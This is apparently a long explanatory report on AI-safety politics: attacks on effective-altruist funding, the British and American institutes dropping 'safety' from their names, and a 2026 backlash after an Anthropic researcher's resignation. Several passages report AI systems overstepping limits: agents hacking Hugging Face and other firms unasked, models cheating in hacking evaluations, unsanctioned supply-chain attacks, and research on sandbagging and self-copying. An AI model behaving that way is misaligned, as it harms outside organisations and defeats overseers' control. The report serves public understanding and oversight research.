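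Lichtenberg acknowledged that no outsider knew why the board had acted. A law firm later reviewed the episode for OpenAI. In its summary of the review, published in March 2024, the company attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. Altman was back in charge by then, and OpenAI had an interest in a dull explanation, so the summary does not settle the matter. But the story of a fight between two camps had already spread, and it made "EA" and "doomer" look like two names for the same people.

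### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In 2023, critics of effective altruist money in Washington mostly objected that it helped AI companies. In October, *Politico* reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which uses money from Open Philanthropy to pay for technology staff in Congress and federal agencies. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) covered the same story, and its headline described the network's purpose as creating AI policies favourable to Silicon Valley. Critics who held this view argued that talk of distant catastrophes kept politicians from regulating products already on sale.

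Sacks made the opposite accusation after he became President Trump's AI adviser. He had already complained repeatedly on his podcast about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", which *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* treated with weary sarcasm. In October 2025, he and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), safety groups said the two men were trying to intimidate their critics.

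By November Sacks had shortened the phrase to "Doomer Industrial Complex", which echoed President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex". He said that EA billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money".

His figures came from Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of think tanks, charities, university groups and blogs concerned with existential risk from AI. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She said they had together put in more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concluded that the movement was top-down, not grassroots.

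Weiss-Blatt got past $1 billion by adding $665 million to the totals from two summaries of public data, which were $500 million and $883 million. In a post on X, she said that both summaries had omitted this money, which belonged to the Future of Life Institute, and that the real figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Buterin gave the institute the $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, so her totals seem to combine money that one group received with money that others paid out. This is a small objection, because Coefficient now expects to commit $1 billion to AI safety in a single year, and Weiss-Blatt cannot reasonably be accused of inventing the scale of the funding.

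Later estimates were much higher. The *New York Post*, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, reported in 2026 that the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion already spent by a network around Coefficient and $37.8 billion more in pledges. Coefficient had given away about $7 billion in total, including grants for malaria and chicken welfare, so the $5.9 billion attributed to AI "doomerism" probably includes much of its spending on other causes.

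In reply to Sacks, Open Philanthropy said it believed in technological progress and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular blog about EA, said the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate. He also questioned whether the supposed propaganda had worked, because most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talked about extinction.

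That was a good answer to Sacks's main evidence, a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought AI would do more good than harm. The gap is real, but a difference between two countries cannot show that donors caused it. Sacks himself made that explanation less likely two months later, when he said in Davos that optimism about AI was lower in Western countries generally (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). If so, the cause is probably something those countries have in common.

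Adelstein's reply has held up less well in one respect. A *Politico* poll in September 2026 found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so worry about extinction was no longer confined to billionaires. But by then AI agents had hacked several outside companies and the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so grants seem an unlikely cause of the change.

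### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration attacked EA by name in the middle of that month, the same week Trump called fears of AI a hoax. "Americanism, not effective altruism," the Defense Department posted on X, adding that the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the US military into submission.

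The post was part of a series. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor on 17 September that the administration was using memes to promote AI and cast effective altruists as the enemy. Memes suit this purpose because they have no room for an argument and work by showing a villain whom the audience can recognise or quickly learn to dislike. Making the villain "people who think advanced AI could escape human control" would have included Altman and Musk.

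A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The memo said that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the EA network and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". One of these connections was Daniela Amodei's husband, who once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried, and it brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

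Very little of this is about AI. The memo works by listing things conservatives dislike near the name of someone who wants AI regulated. Some items have a basis, since EA asks people to value a foreigner's life as much as a neighbour's, and many effective altruists care about animals. The movement's membership also makes it easier to caricature. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of members were left-leaning, 75 per cent white and 68.8 per cent male, and their average age was about 32.

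The word "Americanism" links EA to an older stereotype. In the 1940s and 1950s, American politicians called communists "un-American" and suspected them of being loyal to a foreign cause and of working their way into government under false pretences. Critics of EA had already been using similar language for years. The Beff Jezos post and Naked Capitalism's headline both use "infiltrate", though their writers have almost nothing else in common. A month before the Defense Department's post, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) introduced EA as a movement that asks Americans "to care less about america".

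Suspicion of infiltration by effective altruists is hard to escape, because it can extend to people who plainly disagree with them. In May 2026 a conservative group called Humans First organised a letter asking Trump to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed, including his former strategist Steve Bannon. Effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some of Trump's allies therefore wondered whether it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. It is reasonable to ask about the group's origins, but they are weak evidence that Bannon signed because of effective altruist concerns.

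This dislike extends beyond Trump's side. A Democratic donor invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. It is doubtful that the September campaign changed anyone's mind about AI. Forlini noted that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the campaign began, but the campaign was then about a week old and the hacks were still in the news.

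### Keeping a distance

Anthropic's leaders do not use the label. "I don't identify with that terminology," Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the document that guides its models' behaviour, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement. Curi and Caputo write that the company has been working to distance itself from it.

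None of this contradicts what Time found about the early staff and funders. A person can have friends, colleagues and investors in a movement without joining it, and EA has no membership list to check. The denials have not had much effect on the company's opponents, since the White House memo still described Amodei as a founder of the movement.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, about a week after Roytburg's report on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", but its leadership had decided to look for a new name that February, months before Sacks's post. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives reasons other than stigma. The organisation had begun as what it calls outsourced staff for Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and many outsiders still thought the two were the same. It was now working with many donors and wanted a name that reflected this.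 People also confused it with better-known organisations, and "Open" no longer suited it because it had given up its practice of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with experts. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", a number that multiplies another quantity. The "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness.

Coefficient's stated reasons for changing its name do not include EA, and its old name did not contain the words "effective altruism". When Smith asked about the label in 2026, Berger said that it had "a lot of baggage" and that its reputation had been damaged many times, but that EA's goal of using evidence to help others as much as possible was still close to the core of Coefficient's work. He also said that many of his staff came from outside EA and that Coefficient still paid for much of the movement's infrastructure.

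The new name, Coefficient Giving, did not protect the organisation from its critics, who quickly learned it. By 2026 the Bull Moose Project's report had put "Coefficient Giving" at the centre of the network it described. A new name does not remove a stigma that comes from a donor's identity, because the donor's name appears on every grant.

### From "EA-funded" to "unfounded"

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article about fellowships for reporters who cover AI, states the suspicion that whoever pays for reporting on a subject will sooner or later "shape the beat". That is often true, but it doesn't follow that what the reporters write is false.

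EA's funding is good evidence of its reach. It helps explain why so many congressional staff, think tanks and research groups talk about existential risk, and why they use similar words. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a researcher in Washington who thought EA's influence had led lawmakers to assume the danger is real, and who complained that people had "skipped entirely over" the work on whether there is a risk at all. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. One anonymous complaint does not prove much about Washington, but the reason for the anonymity is evidence that funding also affects what people feel free to say.

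Agreement among organisations is also weaker evidence when they share a funder. If 50 organisations warn of the same danger and one donor chose all 50, partly because they already took the danger seriously, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to 50. This is a reason to give less weight to the number of organisations that agree, but not to an experiment that others can repeat or an argument that readers can check for themselves.

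The philosopher Crary (2024) objects instead that EA spends vast sums and shapes policy with little accountability to the public. This objection does not depend on who is right about AI, since someone could be certain that AI threatens humanity and still dislike a few billionaires deciding who studies the problem. Berger replies that government moves too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. This explains why somebody has to pay, but it does not justify giving the public so little say.

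The more awkward conflict of interest runs opposite to the one Sacks described. TNW points out that the next wave of money for AI safety is likely to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that the recipients are supposed to scrutinise. If those shares fall, the budget for scrutiny will fall too. A group in that position may be tempted to go easy on the companies, or at least to avoid proposals that would shut them down. Exaggerating the danger until the companies were barred from building anything would hurt the group's own donors.

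Sacks's argument would also count against his own claims. *The New York Times* reported that he had used his government position to give technology executives unusual access to the White House and had tried to profit from his ties there. He called the report a hoax, and Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts* mocked his response. If the report was entirely right, that would be a reason to check his claims about AI more carefully, but they could still be true. The same goes for claims by people whose salaries come from Moskovitz.

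Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". The grants also cannot explain why the donors first believed in the risk, since they must have believed in it before they paid anyone to study it.

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has received large grants from Coefficient. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI systems. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether Redwood was inclined to see a rogue AI where others would see a badly configured test. Readers can find out by checking the investigation's evidence of what the agents did, which would be the same whoever had paid for the work.

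## From "safety" to "security" in government

In 2025 Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes for testing advanced AI. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A government can change an agency's duties when it renames it, whereas Coefficient Giving still had the same donors after its name change and so could not escape its critics.

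### "Safety" leaves the summits

The international AI summits had already dropped the word "safety" from their titles. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in India in early 2026.

Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain the first of these changes, because the Seoul summit took place eight months before his inauguration. Safety was still the main business there. Sheehan (2024) recounts in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI companies signed "Frontier AI Safety Commitments" in Seoul and an international panel released a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. By the Paris meeting, both the title and the subject had changed. NPR's report on that meeting, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision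 very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), opened by remarking that the summit series was "becoming less and less about safety". Lawfare describes a similar shift in G7 documents, which focused on risks in 2023 and gave more space to benefits in 2024.

### Vance in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech in Paris on 11 February 2025 by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity instead of AI safety, a line that Andrew Ng welcomed. The full speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains more of an argument than its famous phrases suggest.

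Vance thought safety rules often served the companies that asked for them, and said that when a "massive incumbent" wants such rules, politicians should ask whether the public or the incumbent will benefit. He also connected safety with censorship, citing image generators that had drawn George Washington as Black. He wanted the internet to be safe for children, but thought it was quite different to stop adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation.

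Later in the speech, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop hostile governments from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. He also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". Hodges (2025) quoted this qualification with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, but most other people forgot it.

### New names in London and Washington

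Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributes the new name to the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with defence scientists and form a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

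Officials disagreed about how much was changing. Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but also said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change." Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), said it had shifted to "a clearer, more focused remit". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) instead says the name reflects a broader mandate covering both safety and security.

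Ministers had probably settled on the new name before Vance spoke, though the timing makes it look like a reply to him. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* noted that Britain declined that same week to sign the Paris summit's declaration because it lacked "practical clarity". But Kyle announced the name three days after Vance's speech, along with a joint team at another ministry and an agreement with Anthropic, which would be hard to arrange that quickly. Ministers would still have known what Vance's government thought of AI regulation when they chose the name.

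The American change came on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This was an odd complaint, since conservatives had usually called "safety" the pretext for censorship. He also promised that commercial AI would meet America's national security standards. Carvao (2025), who writes about AI policy at Harvard, found the language "somewhat contradictory". The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name.

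In December 2025 the institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, had launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they said they aimed to "advance AI safety". It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of the technology, and doesn't mention any problem with the word "safety". Australia still has an AI Safety Institute, and the British institute signed an agreement with it in May 2026.

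### What the two words mean

In ordinary English, "safety" means protection from harm in general, and "security" means protection from people who intend harm. Airlines, for example, have safety staff to prevent engine failures and security staff to prevent hijackings.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, defining AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks. It illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows the message has changed. But a checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new number to match. To detect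 her changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key they share.

A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical AI can be well protected against data theft but give bad advice because its training data is biased. Safety and security failures can also cause each other, as when a hacker takes over the car and crashes it. Measures that improve safety can weaken security, and vice versa. For example, publishing how a model works helps engineers find faults but also helps attackers find weaknesses.

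Governments use "security" more broadly than Lin and colleagues, who define it as protecting the AI system from attackers. The British government mostly means protecting the public from people who use AI to attack them. Neither meaning clearly covers an AI that breaks into a company's computers without being hacked or told to. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, that is a safety failure. It becomes a security problem only if the AI itself counts as the enemy, as a reader suggested in reply to an essay by Anton Leicht, calling AI "a potential adversary in its own right".

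Before the renamings, "safety" was commonly the broader category. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* included malicious use among safety risks. Under the new British name, officials have to fit accidents and loss of control under "security", a word that suits them less well than "safety" suits malicious use.

### One word in Chinese

Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both safety and security. The word means freedom from danger, whether from a faulty machine or an enemy, and context usually shows which is meant. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) claims that English is one of the few languages with separate words. German also uses a single word, *Sicherheit*. The linguistics chapter *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) identifies two senses of the Chinese word and concludes that such concepts differ between languages more than many people expect.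 A translator who used *anquan* would give the British institute the same name before and after its 2025 name change.

The double meaning makes some Chinese AI policy documents ambiguous, and Sheehan writes "safety/security" when he cannot tell which sense applies. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. They did so in a passage about disasters, food and drug safety, and biological dangers, and addressed AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that they meant large-scale threats to the public, though it was unclear which ones.

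The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading too much agreement into such documents. Chinese standards issued in March 2025 require developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Sample questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two instead praised the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures.

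Both readings can be right, since they concern different documents. But American conservatives' complaint that "AI safety" means political censorship describes these Chinese standards much better than it describes anything the British or American institutes did.

### What the British institute dropped and kept

Bias was the topic most clearly dropped from the renamed institute's work. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed it from the institute's scope. He also worried about inequality, jobs and the environment. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* predicted that the institute would do less work on misinformation and the effects of AI on society.

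However, bias had never been a large part of the institute's published work. Its blog published about two dozen posts in the year before the renaming, and none of their titles mentions bias. Most of the posts are about tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards on AI models, and safety cases (the structured arguments that Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of misusing). Hogarth exaggerated when he claimed that the focus had always been on security, but his claim had some basis.

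The institute has continued some of the work that TechRadar expected to disappear, on subjects unrelated to spies or criminals. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. Beaumont's list of the year's achievements includes an experiment on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. In February 2026 the institute reported on how much AI helps people with common tasks at work.

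It also kept studying whether AI systems might act against their operators. During 2025 it built a test for early signs that a model could copy itself, and tried ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides how capable it is. By February 2026 it was funding 60 alignment projects, and the total funding available had reached £27 million.

### The 2026 evaluations

The institute's tests of the newest models are the best evidence of whether its safety work continued after the name change. Many of the tests measure hacking, which fits an agency named for security. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was down to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*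 reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that trend. A later version of Mythos completed every attack simulation the institute had at the time.

These results are useful to anyone defending a network, but they are little evidence of whether the AI Security Institute still works on safety in the older sense. Other tests are better evidence that it does. In April 2026 the institute examined whether leading models would sabotage AI safety research. In July it reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services it gets from someone else.

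During one of the institute's routine hacking tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an investigation of why the Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Although the agency had "Security" in its name, it was publicly investigating an attack that no human enemy had ordered, which was very close to the kind of failure that people worried about AI safety had been describing for 20 years.

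So the British work survived, except on bias, and the AI Security Institute still uses the word "safety". It calls itself an organisation for "AI safety and security research", and the cover of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) carries the words "Safety Security Opportunity". Publications cannot show how much ministers listen to the institute, though.

### What changed at the American institute

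The American mandate changed more. Lutnick's list of duties leaves out privacy and workforce skills, which the mandate under Joe Biden had covered, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI, which tests AI products for danger, also has to compare American AI with that of adversaries and oppose foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

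CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing their models. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describes the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", made possible by support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, sees it as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition with other countries.

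CAISI's joint work with the British institute fits both descriptions. In late 2024 the two bodies tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the best American ones. The later work examined a foreign competitor, but three tests are too few to establish a pattern.

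### Was it a good trade?

The best argument for the new names is that the institutes still exist. Vance had publicly mocked "hand-wringing about safety", and an American agency with "safety" in its name was an obvious candidate for closure. Under a new name, its staff could go on testing whether AI can help people make biological weapons, and almost no politician opposes such tests. The renamings also separated dangerous weapons from arguments about bias, roughly as Reed Albergotti and Eliezer Yudkowsky had wanted in 2024.

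The political argument is weaker in Britain, because no senior minister was attacking the institute. The institute has done well since the name change. By December 2025 the UK government was calling its testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025). In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute from the technology department to the centre of government, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The new name may have helped, but the arrival of AI models that could hack a company surely helped too.

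The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made the main case against the change on the day Kyle announced it. The group thought a government that studied only misuse would be like an aviation regulator that checked the pilots and ignored the aeroplanes, because AI might fail in a power grid or on a battlefield without anyone misusing it. It did not object to the US adopting the word "security", provided that the American institute kept working on both misuse and faults in the technology.

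Later events have made this objection fairly weak in Britain. It is stronger in the United States, where Lutnick's department told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI but did not mention such behaviour in American models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the British institute's new partnership with defence scientists as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. It warned that the AI systems themselves have weaknesses that endanger national security. An agency that helps the armed forces adopt AI may find it awkward to report that the AI is unreliable.

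The change also made things harder for everyone who kept using the old word. Kyle's department could have truthfully said that "safety" had always included weapons and cyber-attacks. Instead, it announced the new name together with a promise not to address bias or free speech, which implied that the critics had been right about what "safety" meant. Researchers who still call their work "AI safety" now have to explain why two governments stopped using the term.

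### Leicht's objection

Three days after the British announcement, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that AI safety advocates were wrong to think their problem was the brand. He was writing more about campaigners for new laws than about government laboratories, and he had noticed that many of these campaigners planned to say "AI security" to Republicans.

In his account, they had succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI. Experts explained the technology to people such as Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and warned them about it. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and an aide could find in one search which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation.

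Leicht also thought the movement had no political leverage. People told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not base their votes on them. Republicans associated the rules with Democrats, yet Democrats had not campaigned on them and barely responded to Vance's speech. The remaining option was "Secret Congress", a nickname for the quiet deals that both parties make on subjects that get little public attention. Such deals do not work for expensive policies like slowing down a booming industry.

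A new word alone would solve none of this. Leicht imagines Saulus, the head of AI safety, returning to Congress as Paulus, the head of AI security, with the same proposals. Somebody will ask him what the difference is, and "security sounds great to Republicans" is not a good answer. Leicht thinks a new name can help if it marks a real change of agenda, but the change has to come first. He complained that advocates spent far more time discussing how to signal a shift than deciding which of their 2023 proposals to give up.

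Many of them did not want to give up the central aim. In the discussion of *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply to Leicht, one reader said that preventing AI from killing people might be unsexy, but "it's still the thing I care about".

The two institutes' experience partly supports Leicht's view. The American institute changed its duties as well as its name, and the administration that disliked "AI safety" kept it. The British institute changed much less and still prospered. Unlike campaigners, though, it had a minister who had chosen its new name, so it did not have to persuade anyone that it had changed.

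Leicht thought a serious accident could change the politics without any rebranding, but that it was reckless to wait for one. The 2026 hacks may have been such an accident, but his distinction between what people tell pollsters and what they vote on still applies to the *Politico* poll that September.

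## The campaign against AI safety advocates in September 2026

The hacks of July 2026 alarmed people in the industry, but the argument about extinction reached a mass audience only in September, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Within a week, the heads of three AI companies called for slower progress, and President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

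### Seven posts on X

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, when a language model learns from an enormous body of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI over similar worries in 2024.

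Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The admission was arguably bigger news than the resignation, since Hubinger was staying.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that Dario Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years, and said the tone and timing had "struck a nerve". Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks people outside the industry had begun to feel during 2026 that they ought to care about AI, because of the attack on Hugging Face and because OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem,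 a famous question in mathematics.

Many people had already begun to dislike AI companies for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that in February and March, three trackers found majority opposition to data centres for the first time. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's posts, 64 per cent said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. People who already resent AI companies over their electricity bills may be quick to believe an insider who calls those companies reckless.

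Anderson Cooper soon interviewed Coxon on television, as did Bret Baier of Fox News, which few conservatives would consider a liberal outlet. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, blamed the coverage on "AI hysteria" and summarized Coxon's pitch as a demand for government regulation at home and abroad.

Other critics attacked Coxon personally. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained of an attempt to assassinate Coxon's character, apparently from the right. One widely shared thread called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Others called him an entry-level employee or lied about how long he had worked at Anthropic, possibly after reading an inaccurate AI-written profile.

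Accounts of Coxon's length of service also differed. Axios described him as a "low-level" employee of four months, and Tenbarge passed on a report that he had lasted about six weeks. Both figures count only his time at Anthropic and leave out more than two years at OpenAI, where he saw most of what he was describing. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, put "AI researcher" in quotation marks. Coxon's experience made him a good source on what researchers at those companies privately believe, but it gave him much less authority on whether they were right.

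### Amodei calls for a slower pace

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. On 12 September he published an essay on what to do, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", hacking targets nobody had asked them to hack and sacrificing themselves for the group. They did little damage, but he worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

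He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did.

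In January, Amodei had told other people to avoid "doomerism". By September he was complaining that people had accused Anthropic of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture" because of its warnings. He still thought the pause campaigners had been wrong in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying those weaker models to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. The pause campaigners could reply that they had wanted development to stop before anyone built something dangerous enough to study.

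Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed too, but said that "pacing" did not mean "stopping". More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the idea in July. The label "doomer", when used to mean an outsider who doesn't know how the technology works, fit these people poorly.

### The "Hoax Buster"

Trump replied on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on his own social network. In the posts, quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that America already had one. The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview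 at a conference in Los Angeles run by the podcast *All-In*. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had added AI fears to the list of things he calls hoaxes. Trump has also used the word for the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, climate change, his impeachments and the Epstein files. His supporters have had about ten years to learn that it implies hostile experts and Democrats have made something up to hurt him, so they could count AI's critics among these opponents without knowing anything about AI.

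"Hoax" is a harsher charge than "doomer" because it accuses someone of spreading a claim they know is false. A doomer may be gloomy, hysterical or bad at forecasting, but he presumably believes what he is saying. Trump's own account of the motive did not fit the hoax charge very well. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". An obvious answer is that they might be frightened, which would mean they believe the risk is real.

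Other people around Trump were more careful. David Sacks, his AI adviser, told Altman and Amodei that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they did not, he said, everyone would know it was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop" (a psychological operation to manipulate voters). Vice President JD Vance said that people who thought they were building Frankenstein should first stop.

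This is a fair challenge, and critics on the left made it too. A company that sincerely expects a catastrophe can stop building without waiting for Congress. But a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and an agreement between competitors to slow down can break the law, so the second step of Amodei's plan needs the government. Sacks was asking the companies to prove their sincerity by doing the part of the plan that works worst when one company acts alone.

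### Ten thousand tweets

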